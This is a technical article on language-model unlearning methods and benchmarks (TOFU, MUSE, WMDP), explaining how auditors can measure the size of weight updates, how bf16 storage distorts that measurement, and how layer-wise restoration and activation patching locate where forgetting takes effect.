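# How much language model unlearning changes a model's weights, and where

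## What unlearning methods do to a model's weights

Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen part of its training data. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask for the deletion of their data, authors object when a large language model recites their books, and developers may want a model to lose knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Training a new model from scratch without the unwanted text would reliably solve the problem, but it is too expensive to do on request. Researchers therefore fine-tune the existing model, training it a little further until it stops producing the unwanted content. The content may still be in the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training sets) even if it no longer appears in the output. Anyone who has the weights from before and after unlearning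 can compare them to look for evidence of whether the content was removed.

### Original, unlearned and retrained models

An unlearning method is meant to remove the influence of one set of data, the *forget set*, without changing the model's behaviour on another, the *retain set*. It turns the *original model*, which has learned both sets, into the *unlearned model*. The standard for judging the unlearned model is a *retrained model*, one trained without the forget set.

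Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that an unlearned model should behave approximately like the retrained model. For a large language model, they note, the retrained model usually does not exist, because retraining costs too much and outside auditors cannot access proprietary training data. They therefore use a looser goal, that the model should no longer memorize the forget set and should keep everything else.

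The looser goal can mislead because a model that never saw the forget set still gets some of it right. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on invented author biographies, leaving out those in the forget set. The model still predicted 61% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in answers about the omitted authors, presumably because much of an answer follows from grammar and the question. An unlearned model that scores near zero on such a test therefore does worse than if it had never seen the forget set.

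The retrained model is a reference for behaviour only. Training the same model twice with different random seeds gives two different sets of weights. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *TOFU* that it may also give different probabilities on the forget set. The distance between an unlearned model's weights and a retrained model's weights therefore depends on the seed and has no natural zero. Maini and colleagues also cite an earlier theoretical result that in certain scenarios nobody can audit unlearning, even with access to the whole training trajectory.

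### One objective, four losses

Most methods minimize a sum of two terms, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, the first term penalizes remaining knowledge of the forget set, the second penalizes damage on the retain set, and α sets their relative importance. The retain term is usually either the ordinary training loss on retain text or a penalty on how far the model's output probabilities move from the original model's (a KL divergence). Either one resists only the weight changes that affect the model's predictions on the retain text.

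**Gradient ascent** is ordinary training with the sign reversed. Write π(y|x) for the probability the model gives to answer y after prompt x. Training lowers −log π(y|x), and gradient ascent raises it, which is the same as minimizing

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

Gradient ascent tries to reverse learning by raising the model's loss on the data it should forget, but that loss can rise without limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows the problem in a simple classifier, where the gradient on the weights of the correct class is (1 − p)·x, with p the probability of the correct class and x the input. The gradient is close to zero while the model is sure of the answer. Once the model has forgotten the answer, the gradient reaches full size and stays there, so the weights keep changing long after they need to.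 In language models, the paper reports what it calls catastrophic collapse, in which usefulness on other tasks drops to zero and the output turns to gibberish.

**Gradient difference** adds the retain set:

$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(\text{forget set}) + L(\text{retain set})$$

with L the ordinary training loss, and with one retain example drawn for every forget example in the version of Maini and colleagues. Where the two sets depend on the same weights in the same way, the two gradients partly cancel, and the net movement goes where they differ. This slows the damage, at a price that depends on how tightly the retain term holds. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, scored models from 0 to 100 on questions about news articles. The original model had 55.2 on the retain articles. Plain gradient ascent took that to 0, adding the retain loss saved 27.3, and adding the KL penalty instead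 saved 44.8. But the model with the KL penalty also kept 50.2 on the forget articles, where the original had 63.9 and a retrained model 33.1. Nor does the retain term cure the missing floor: Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that gradient ascent with a retain loss also peaked early and then fell apart.

**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** changes the forget term itself. It comes from direct preference optimization, a technique that trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. NPO treats each forget example as the worse answer and drops the better one, which leaves

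$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient with each example multiplied by a weight

$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\,\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\,\beta} + \pi_{\text{orig}}^{\,\beta}}$$

At the start the two models are identical and w is 1, so NPO begins exactly as gradient ascent does. As the answer becomes less likely than it was under the original model, w shrinks towards 0 and the example stops contributing to the update. How quickly this happens depends on β. At the common setting of 0.1, w falls to one half only when the probability of the whole answer has dropped by a factor of about 59,000. For an answer of 20 tokens, this means each token is on average a little over half as likely as before.

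The NPO paper proves that, in logistic regression with forget examples that barely overlap, the distance of the weights from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, while the language-model experiments use AdamW, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. When a gradient shrinks everywhere at once, AdamW largely scales the step back up. NPO's shrinking gradient is therefore a good reason to expect less runaway movement, especially when a retain term can take over the direction of the update, but it does not guarantee a small update. NPO's weaker gradient can also forget less. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared the effects of the two gradients and found that gradient ascent had both the greater magnitude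 and the stronger removal.

These three losses act on the output probabilities, and their gradients flow back into every layer unless someone freezes part of the model. **Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** acts on the inside. It picks one layer ℓ and looks at the activations there, the vector of numbers that the layer passes on for each token. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets it out, the forget loss pulls the activations on forget text towards a fixed random vector, and the retain loss ties the activations on retain text to those of the original model:

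$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\,\| h_\ell(x_f) - c\,u \|^2, \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\,\| h_\ell(x_r) - h_\ell^{\text{orig}}(x_r) \|^2$$

The vector u has length 1, and c sets the target's magnitude. A variant called Adaptive RMU scales c to the size of the original activations. The later layers keep their old weights but receive meaningless activations when the model processes forget text. The loss reaches its minimum when the activations match the target, so RMU, like NPO, has a stopping point.

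RMU also changes very few weights. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) found in *The WMDP Benchmark* that it is enough to compute the loss at layer ℓ and train only layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ, which saves memory. In a 32-layer model, this leaves 29 layers unchanged. One edition of the paper calls the method CUT and trains the same three layers, but derives the target direction from prompts such as "You are a novice at" a topic. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the default differently, with RMU perturbing a short window of layers and updating only one. An auditor with the weights from before and after unlearning can check which layers were updated, because the difference is exactly zero in any layer that was not.

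### What the benchmarks ask a model to forget

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from three benchmarks, and they differ in where the unwanted knowledge came from.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, all written by GPT-4. Because the authors are invented, no model has learned about them beforehand. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on all 4,000 pairs, which raised the overlap between its answers and the true ones from 0.36 to 0.98 on a scale of 0 to 1. They then tested unlearning methods on removing 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. The main score, *forget quality*, is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that compares the distribution of truth ratios with that of a retrained model. The truth ratio for a question is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of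 a reworded right answer. *Model utility* is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the remaining authors, real authors and world facts, so a single measurement near zero makes the whole score low.

Researchers usually count a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. This is generous, because a high p-value means only that the test failed to tell two models apart, and the 1% split has only 40 questions. Results also vary widely between studies. Zhang, Lin and colleagues reported that, on Llama-2-7B, NPO with a retain loss was the only method to pass on the 10% split while keeping most of the model's utility. When Kim and colleagues ran NPO as a baseline on three newer Llama models, its forget quality on that split was 0.00 on all three. They were promoting a rival method and may have tuned NPO less carefully, but the gap is wide enough that a single TOFU score should not be quoted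 as a property of a method. TOFU is still heavily used, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for language models.

MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) uses real text. Its NEWS dataset contains BBC articles from after August 2023, and its BOOKS dataset contains the Harry Potter novels, with articles from a fan wiki as the retain set. MUSE starts with base models that had not seen the text and fine-tunes them on it. Four of its six criteria are whether the unlearned model continues passages word for word, whether it answers questions about their content, how well it performs on the retain set, and whether an attacker could tell that the forget set was in the training data. The attacker test compares the probability the model assigns to the forget text with the probability it assigns to similar text it never saw, then checks the result against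 a retrained model. A deviation in either direction counts as a leak, because text with an unusually low probability also stands out. The other two criteria test larger forget sets and repeated unlearning requests, and utility fell with both.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. It tests knowledge the model picked up in pretraining, its first long pass over a large part of the internet, rather than facts planted by researchers. The forget set only approximates the sources of that knowledge, with biology papers for biosecurity and text from GitHub for cybersecurity. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn the chemistry. Each question has four choices, so successful unlearning brings accuracy close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, with little loss on MMLU, a broad exam of general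 knowledge. Li and colleagues' CUT method lowered the accuracy of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU. However, accuracy dropped sharply on the MMLU subjects closest to the unlearned topics, virology and computer security.

The origin of the knowledge affects what an audit can compare. In TOFU and MUSE, a short fine-tuning run adds the knowledge, so an experimenter can keep the weights from before that run. Producing a retrained model then takes only one more fine-tuning run, and the experimenter can check directly whether unlearning reversed the earlier weight changes. WMDP allows no comparison with earlier weights or a retrained model. No one has a copy of Zephyr trained on everything except virology, so chance-level accuracy has to serve as the reference. Knowledge from pretraining may also be stored differently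 in the weights from facts added by a few epochs of fine-tuning, so a result on TOFU does not necessarily carry over to a model that has to forget something it learned in pretraining.

### The update, and what an auditor wants to know about it

The *update* is the unlearned weights minus the original weights. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, write it for a single weight matrix as

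$$\Delta W = W_{\text{unlearned}} - W_{\text{original}}$$

and one can equally take it over the whole model. Computing it needs both sets of weights and nothing else, no forget set and no knowledge of the method.

An auditor would normally report the size of an unlearning update as its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by the norm of the original weights. This ratio is probably small. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that MUSE uses a learning rate of 0.00001 and TOFU the same or less, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak of 0.0003. AdamW moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in a single step. In the NPO paper's runs on the 1% split of TOFU, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth step, by which time no weight can have moved by much more than 0.00006.

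RMU updates only a few layers by design. Full fine-tuning with the other three losses can change weights anywhere in the model. Abitante and colleagues argue that small learning rates make these changes diffuse, though they infer this from the training set-up.

The rank of a weight update is the number of independent directions in which it acts, and even a large update could in principle have a low rank. Some unlearning methods impose a low rank by training a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a product of two thin matrices added to a frozen weight matrix. For other methods, researchers have to measure the rank, usually as an effective rank, which is the number of directions needed to capture a stated share of the update, such as 95%.

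An auditor can test unlearning by disturbing the unlearned model and checking whether the forgotten answers return. Rounding the weights to a coarse grid, called quantization, can be enough to bring them back. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that methods with a retain term left on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. The auditor can also add noise, prune the model or partly reverse the update. *Relearning* is the return of forgotten answers when someone trains the unlearned model further, on part of the forget set or on other text. Any model will learn the forget set if trained on it for long enough, so the return of the answers proves little unless one knows how quickly a retrained model would have learned them.

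## Measuring how large the weight change is

To measure an update, an auditor loads the original and unlearned checkpoints, matches their weight matrices by name and subtracts each pair. The auditor should convert both checkpoints to 32-bit numbers before summing the squared differences, because adding up a billion tiny squares in 16-bit arithmetic loses most of them. If the unlearning code added a padding token to the vocabulary, the embedding matrices (the tables that hold one vector per token) will differ in shape, and the auditor can compare only the rows they share. If the method trained a low-rank adapter, the released file may hold only two thin matrices, B and A, which change the weights by (α/r)BA, where r is the rank and α is a scaling constant. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) uses the norm of that product to measure unlearning in vision-language models.

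### Four numbers from one subtraction

The Frobenius norm of the update to one matrix is

$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \Delta W_{ij}^2}$$

For the whole model, one adds the squared norms of all the matrices and takes the root, which gives ‖Δ‖. The other three numbers follow from the same subtraction, with n the number of weights:

$$\text{relative size} = \frac{\|\Delta\|}{\|W_{\text{original}}\|}, \qquad \text{change per weight} = \frac{\|\Delta\|}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{share unchanged} = \frac{\#\{i : \Delta_i = 0\}}{n}$$

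Papers differ in how they combine the norms of individual matrices. *One Modality to Forget Them All* sums the norms within each layer. For seven matrices with equal norms, this gives 7 times one norm, while taking the square root of the summed squares gives about 2.6 times.

The norm of the weight change grows with the number of weights, so it means little without that number. Dividing by the norm of the original weights corrects for this, but a large change to a few matrices can then look small because the divisor includes all the others. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reduces that problem by reporting the average relative distance for each Transformer block separately.

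The change per weight is a root mean square, so it may not match the change in any actual weight. An update of 0.00002 to every weight has the same root mean square as an update of 0.002 to one weight in ten thousand. The share of weights left unchanged would distinguish these two cases, but it ignores how far the other weights moved and depends heavily on the number format of the files.

None of the four measures gives the direction of the change. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, until they were a distance of 202 from the original weights. The model's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions barely changed, from 58.3% to 58.2%. RMU moved the same model's weights a distance of only 26.3 but lowered its accuracy to 47.9%.

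Shiromani (2026), in the single-author preprint *What a Weight Update Buys*, divides an update's effect on the model's next-token probabilities by the average effect of random weight changes of the same size. The ratio was about 5 for supervised fine-tuning and between roughly 400 and 23,000 for direct preference optimization (DPO), the technique NPO is based on. An unlearning update can therefore be tiny by every measure above and still change the model's answers completely.

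### Why the updates come out small

Low learning rates are the most obvious cause of the small weight change. MUSE and TOFU use rates no higher than $10^{-5}$, and TOFU's go down to $5\times10^{-7}$. Zhang and colleagues report a range of $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ for RWKU, a benchmark on forgetting real-world knowledge. Pretraining used $10^{-4}$ for the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 and $1.5\times10^{-4}$ for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The unlearning rates are at least ten times lower than these because higher ones tend to badly damage the model. Low-rank adapters tolerate higher rates, and Abitante and colleagues tried $10^{-4}$ and $7\times10^{-4}$ for theirs.

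With AdamW, the learning rate largely determines how far each weight moves. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) shows that, ignoring weight decay, one step can change a weight by at most 7.3 times the learning rate under PyTorch's default settings. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that the change per step is usually close to the learning rate in stable training. At that step size, a hundred steps with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ would move a weight by about 0.001 if they all went in the same direction, and by about 0.0001 if their signs were random. Unlearning runs are also short because the forget set is small.

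The retain loss holds the weights back in a different way. A KL penalty is zero at the start, when the two models are identical, and its pull grows as they separate. For a small update it is approximately

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F \Delta$$

where F, the Fisher matrix, records how strongly each direction in weight space affects the predictions on the retain text. Take one direction with sensitivity λ, a forget loss that pushes along it with a constant gradient g, and a retain weight α. The two forces balance at

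$$|\Delta| = \frac{g}{\alpha\lambda}$$

Doubling α halves the distance in that direction. Where λ is close to zero, the retain loss has almost no effect, and only the number and length of the steps limit the movement. *QUAIL* (2026) gives a practical range of 2 to 300 for α and concludes that it strongly discourages weight changes that could hurt the retain set. However, because AdamW rescales its gradients, a retain loss reduces the distance mainly by turning later steps back toward the starting weights, and much less by shortening each step.

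### Distances measured on TOFU and WMDP

Chen and colleagues measured the distance between original and unlearned models on TOFU for two sizes of Llama 3.2. They averaged the results over the splits that remove 1%, 5% and 10% of the invented authors, and reported each split separately in an appendix. Besides the four fine-tuning methods, they tested selective pruning, which zeroes the neurons that respond more strongly to forget text than to retain text.

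| Method | 1B, average | 1B, by split (1%, 5%, 10%) | 3B, average | 3B, by split (1%, 5%, 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.875 | 0.361, 0.936, 1.311 | 1.363 | 0.576, 1.473, 2.041 |
| Gradient difference | 0.569 | 0.314, 0.614, 0.773 | 0.937 | 0.503, 1.046, 1.257 |
| NPO | 0.748 | 0.353, 0.819, 1.065 | 1.506 | 1.032, 2.024, 2.559 |
| RMU | 0.769 | 0.284, 0.749, 1.264 | 1.488 | 0.877, 2.272, 3.082 |
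| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 121.7, 119.8, 120.1 | 191.9 | 192.3, 191.7, 191.8 |
| Retrained model | – | 2.781, 2.975, 3.255 | – | 4.760, 4.994, 5.282 |

Two averages in the paper's main table are doubtful. For the 3B model, the table gives 1.506 for NPO and 1.488 for RMU, but the arithmetic means of the splits are well above these, at 1.87 and 2.08. The other averages agree with their splits to within about 1%.

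The first two rows show that the retain loss keeps the weights closer to the original. On the 1B model, gradient difference ended 13% closer than gradient ascent on the smallest split and 41% closer on the largest. Distance also grows more slowly than the amount of data. The 10% split has ten times as many examples as the 1% split, and presumably about ten times as many steps, but gradient ascent moved the weights only 3.6 times as far. Successive steps must therefore partly cancel.

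Two unlearning methods can move a model's weights a similar distance and produce very different models. With the 1B model on the 10% split, gradient ascent moved the weights a distance of 1.311 and left a utility of zero, while RMU moved them 1.264 and kept a utility of 0.577, close to the retrained model's 0.593.

Llama-3.2-1B has about 1.24 billion weights, and the square root of that is about 35,200. Dividing the norm of NPO's update, 0.748, by 35,200 gives a change of about 0.000021 per weight. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, the norm of the whole model is about 0.02 × 35,200, or 704, and the update is about 0.11% of that.

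The table provides a check on the assumed 0.02. Selective pruning removed 5% of the weights in the MLP matrices (the feed-forward part of each block), which is about 40 million weights in this model. Zeroing a weight changes it by its full size, so the distance of about 120 is the norm of the removed weights, and their root mean square is 0.019. Pruning produces distances 160 times those of NPO because it moves each weight it removes about a thousand times as far as NPO does, though it changes only a small fraction of the weights.

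It is not entirely clear which matrices the distance covers. Chen and colleagues define it over all the parameters, but for a separate score they list only seven projection matrices per block (four in attention, three in the MLP). In a noise test, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to every MLP weight of Qwen2.5-14B, about 10.2 billion weights. Multiplying 0.002 by the square root of that count gives 202, exactly the distance they report, so the distance includes the MLP matrices in full. The test does not show whether it also includes the embeddings. For NPO on the 1B model, leaving the embeddings out of the count would raise the change per weight from 0.000021 to 0.000024, which is a tolerable uncertainty.

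Unlearning losses don't guarantee a small update. On the WMDP cybersecurity task, gradient difference moved Qwen2.5-14B's weights by 507.1, compared with 464.1 for selective pruning. If the model's weights are typically 0.02 in size, 507.1 works out to about 20% of its norm. On Zephyr, the 7-billion-parameter model from the WMDP paper, gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO each moved the weights by between 25 and 28 and reduced MMLU accuracy to chance. Chen and colleagues mark all these runs as degenerate and exclude them from their rankings. Small updates result from researchers choosing settings that keep the model usable.

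### What 16-bit storage does to the measurement

Most developers release weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Neighboring bf16 values near a weight w are between |w|/256 and |w|/128 apart, so the gaps are wider for larger weights. Near 0.02 the gap is 0.00012, so a weight of 0.02 has to change by more than 0.00006 before its stored value changes, and then the stored value moves by 0.00012. NPO's average change of 0.000021 is about a third of that threshold. If every weight in the model were near 0.02, the same norm could come from 3% of the weights changing by 0.00012 while the rest stayed the same.

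How much rounding matters depends on when it happens. Rounding a finished model once, when saving it, can leave the norm of the update nearly unchanged. Shiromani twice re-ran the published DPO recipe of OLMo-2-1B, an openly documented language model, and kept the weights in 32 bits. The released update, stored in bf16, was only 0.3% to 0.9% smaller than the updates from the two re-runs, although 47.9% of the released model's weights were bit-for-bit identical to their starting values. The released update's relative size was 0.085%, close to the estimate for NPO above.

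Rounding after every training step does far more damage. When the trainable weights themselves are in bf16, any step smaller than half the gap between adjacent bf16 values is lost, and the next step starts from the same value. Shiromani found that training Qwen2.5-0.5B this way left 99% of its weights unchanged at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, the lowest rate in TOFU, about 90% at $5\times10^{-6}$, and 36% to 46% at $5\times10^{-5}$. At the two lower rates, the same recipe with 32-bit weights moved the model between 1.5 and 14 times as far. Two labs could run the same unlearning method with otherwise identical settings and report distances that differ tenfold because one trained with bf16 weights and the other with 32-bit weights.

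The usual way to avoid losing small updates to rounding is to keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights. The optimizer updates this copy, and the model computes with a version rounded to bf16. In reinforcement-learning runs at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same at each step. The master copy still recorded the small changes, which can add up over many steps until they change the rounded weights.

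After a short run, the weight changes may not have grown large enough to survive rounding to bf16. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that one optimizer step raised a 32-bit model's score on 64 logic puzzles from 0.17 to 0.84, while the copy rounded to bf16 stayed at 0.19 for three steps. Unlearning runs can be almost as short, such as the six steps of gradient ascent on the smallest TOFU split. An auditor should therefore test forgetting on the saved file, because results from the model in memory may not carry over.

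Someone with access to the training code can find out whether there is a master copy of the weights by printing the number format of the trainable weights when the code builds the optimizer. If they are in bf16 and the optimizer is PyTorch's plain AdamW, there is no master copy. Reading the code is less reliable. Singh read the source code for one robot model and judged its default recipe safe, then found at runtime that 96.6 million of its 99.9 million trainable weights were in bf16. With only the weight files, an auditor can at least check whether the last 16 bits of every 32-bit number are zero. If they are, the values went through bf16 at some point, even if the file is labeled as 32-bit.

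Storage precision also makes the share of unchanged weights hard to interpret, because rounding can erase small updates. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared bf16 checkpoints before and after training and found that typically 0.6% to 18.8% of weights were unchanged after supervised fine-tuning, against 36% to 92% after reinforcement learning, which uses lower learning rates. A high share can therefore result from small updates rather than a targeted edit. Embeddings can also raise the share, because the rows for tokens absent from the training text may receive no gradient.

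### Comparing one update with another

Raw distances grow with model size even if every weight moves by the same amount. In the table, gradient ascent moved the 3B model 1.56 times as far as the 1B model. Dividing each distance by the square root of the number of weights gives almost equal values for the two runs, 0.000024 and 0.000025 per weight (calculated).

Models also differ in how large their weights are, so a larger weight change in absolute terms can be a smaller relative one. RMU moved Qwen2.5-14B by 26.3 and Zephyr by 4.7, but the pruning distances for the two models imply that a typical MLP weight is about 0.021 in Qwen and only 0.003 in Zephyr. If the other weights are of similar size, RMU changed Qwen by about 1.1% of its norm and Zephyr by about 1.8%. The relative change was larger in the weights RMU targeted. Chen and colleagues' RMU runs on WMDP target just three matrices,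 and relative to those alone the change was roughly 9% in Qwen and 11% in Zephyr. These weight sizes and percentages are all calculated.

Any report should list the change to the embeddings separately. In Llama-3.2-1B the embedding matrix holds 263 million weights, a fifth of the model and nearly 16 times as many as the next-largest matrix, so it can dominate both the norm of the update and the norm used to scale it. The model uses the same matrix for input and output, so a script that loads it under two names will count it twice.

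In the released models that Shiromani measured, supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by about 15% of their norm, while DPO and reinforcement learning changed them by about 0.1% or less. NPO on TOFU changed them by an estimated 0.11%, similar to DPO and reinforcement learning. But the runs differed in length, data and learning rate, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale and cannot show whether an unlearning update is unusual.

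A fairer baseline is an ordinary fine-tune. The auditor trains the original model on neutral text with the same optimizer, learning rates, batch size, number of steps and number format as the unlearning run, then measures the distance in the same way. This baseline should be stable, since Shiromani's two re-runs of the DPO recipe, with the data in different orders, ended within 1% of each other. If the unlearning update is no larger than the ordinary one, its size reflects the training settings rather than anything specific to forgetting.

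Where a retrained model exists, its distance from the original model belongs in the report too. The last row of the table presumably gives this distance for each retrained model. For the 1B model it is 2.8 to 3.3, more than twice the distance of any fine-tuning method on the same split. Most of it probably comes from running the training a second time rather than from leaving out the forget set, since leaving out 1% of the authors already gives 2.781 and leaving out ten times as many raises that only to 3.255. Training a second copy of the original model on all the data with another random seed would show how much distance comes from rerunning the training alone.

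The distance from the unlearned model to the retrained one is also worth computing, but it cannot be smaller than the difference between their distances from the original model. On the 5% split, NPO moved the 1B model by 0.819, and the retrained model was 2.975 from the original. Even if NPO had moved the weights directly toward the retrained model, they would still have been 2.16 away from it.

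## Finding which layers and modules changed

An auditor can locate an unlearning update in two ways. Subtracting the original weights from the unlearned ones, layer by layer, shows where the weights changed. Restoring parts of the original model and repeating questions about the material it was trained to forget shows which changes suppress the answers. The two tests can identify different layers because a small change early in a network alters what later layers compute.

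### Where the weights moved

Each layer of a Llama-type model has seven large matrices, four in attention (query, key, value and output) and three in the MLP (gate, up and down). The auditor computes the norm of the update to each matrix and arranges the norms in a grid, with one row per layer and one column per module. The embeddings, the output matrix and the normalization gains (short vectors that rescale the activations) need separate entries.

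Matrices of the same kind usually have the same shape in every layer, so the auditor can compare raw norms down a column but not across a row. In Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP matrix has 14 times as many weights as the key matrix. If training moves every weight by the same amount, the norm of the MLP update is 3.7 times as large. Computing the change per weight and the relative size for each matrix separately removes this effect. Both belong in the profile, because a matrix with small original weights can have an ordinary change per weight and a large relative change. To describe concentration in a single number, the auditor can take a layer's share of the squared norm:

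$$\text{share}_\ell = \frac{\|\Delta_\ell\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

The layers' shares of the total change add up to 1 if the total covers only the layers. If an update changed all 32 layers of a model equally, each layer would have about 3% of the change and the last eight would have 25%, so a claim that "most of the change is in the last eight layers" should mean that their share is well over 25%.

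A peak in the profile may reflect the method's design. RMU changes only a few consecutive layers, and adapters attached only to the attention matrices leave every MLP matrix unchanged. The zeros in these cases result from the developer's choice of what to train, so they don't show where the model stored the knowledge. An auditor can learn something about the model from a peak only if training could change every layer, as in full fine-tuning with gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO.

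Even a peak that the unlearning method didn't impose may be unrelated to forgetting. The baseline for comparison is the neutral-text fine-tune described earlier. If its update also peaks in the last layers, the peak comes from fine-tuning in general.

Rounding can also produce misleading zeros. A normalization gain of 0.5 in bf16 has to move by about 0.002 before its stored value changes, and a short run at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ will rarely move it that far. An unchanged gain is therefore weak evidence that the developer froze it.

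### Where the change takes effect

To test one part of the model, such as one kind of matrix in a window of neighboring layers, the auditor copies that part's original weights into the unlearned model and asks the forget questions. If the forgotten answers return, the forgetting depended on the changes in that part. The auditor should also ask some retain questions to check that the hybrid model still works normally, then undo the copy before testing the next part.

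Restoring one part at a time can miss changes that duplicate each other. If two layers each suppress an answer, restoring only one leaves the other still suppressing it, so the answer doesn't return. The auditor can detect these changes by doing the reverse, copying the unlearned version of a part into the original model. If the answers disappear, that part alone is enough to cause the forgetting.

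An auditor can quickly narrow down which layers are responsible for the lost answers by testing a series of hybrid models. Each hybrid has the unlearned weights up to layer ℓ and the original weights above it, with ℓ rising one layer at a time. The series starts with the original model and ends with the unlearned one, and the hybrids stop giving the answers somewhere in between.

*Activation patching* replaces some of a model's activations without changing its weights. The auditor runs the original model on a question and saves its activations at some point in the network. The auditor then runs the unlearned model on the same text, overwrites its activations at that point with the saved ones, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation.

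Restoring a matrix undoes only the changes to that matrix, while patching in an activation from the original model also undoes the effects of changes in all earlier layers. Suppose RMU has trained layers 5, 6 and 7 of a 32-layer model. The weights from layer 8 upward are unchanged, so the weight profile is zero there and restoring those weights does nothing. But copying in the original model's hidden states (the activations that pass from one layer to the next) after layer 20 fully restores every answer, because layers 21 to 32 have their original weights and now receive their original inputs. An auditor who had only the patching result might wrongly conclude that unlearning had changed something near layer 20.

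### The 2024 patching experiments

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of test to find which parts of a model produce the forgetting. They unlearned ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games, from each of two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. The training text came from OLMo's own pretraining data and a public replica of Llama's, so the experiment concerned knowledge from pretraining, unlike TOFU. The two unlearning methods were DPO and a version of gradient difference with a KL penalty.

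The experiment relies on a common view of the MLP as a memory. For a hidden state x, the MLP computes

$$m = f(W_K x), \qquad \text{output} = m\,W_V$$

The matrix $W_K$ compares x with learned patterns and produces a list of coefficients m, one per neuron. Each row of $W_V$ is a value vector, which adds certain content to the output, and its coefficient sets how much. On this view, facts sit mainly in the value vectors, and the coefficients control their retrieval. (In Llama, the gate and up matrices together do the work of $W_K$.)

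Hong and colleagues restored five neighboring layers at a time and scored the result by how much closer the model's logits (its raw scores for the next token) came to those of the original model:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(\text{restored},\ \text{original})}{\text{MSE}(\text{unlearned},\ \text{original})}$$

A score of 0 means the restoration had no effect, and 1 means the logits match the original model's. The score is an average over 30 generated tokens on ten questions per concept. Because restoring attention in one layer also changes the MLP coefficients in later layers, Hong and colleagues ran a second version that kept the other components in their unlearned state.

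| Part restored | What they put back | Recovery | Recovery with the other parts held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | Weights | Below 0.001 in every window | Very small |
| Attention outputs, middle or late layers | Activations | Above 0.3 | At most about 0.08 (LLaMA) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
| MLP coefficients, last two or three layers | Activations | 0.8 or above | 0.8 or above |
| Attention outputs and MLP coefficients together | Activations | Peak above 0.9 | – |

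Most of the effect of unlearning therefore passes through the MLP coefficients of the final layers. Attention contributes mainly by changing those coefficients. Hong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning left the knowledge in the value vectors intact and changed how the model retrieves it. They also found that answers to unrelated questions drifted further from the original answers as unlearning progressed.

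The contrast in the table is harder to interpret than it looks, because the experiment restored the value vectors as weights but the coefficients as activations. The last layer's coefficients depend on both its own $W_K$ and the hidden state produced by the earlier layers, so patching them in also undoes the effects of weight changes in those earlier layers. The experiment therefore shows that the forgetting acts through the final MLPs, but not that the weight changes responsible are there. Restoring the original $W_K$ in the same windows would have tested that directly.

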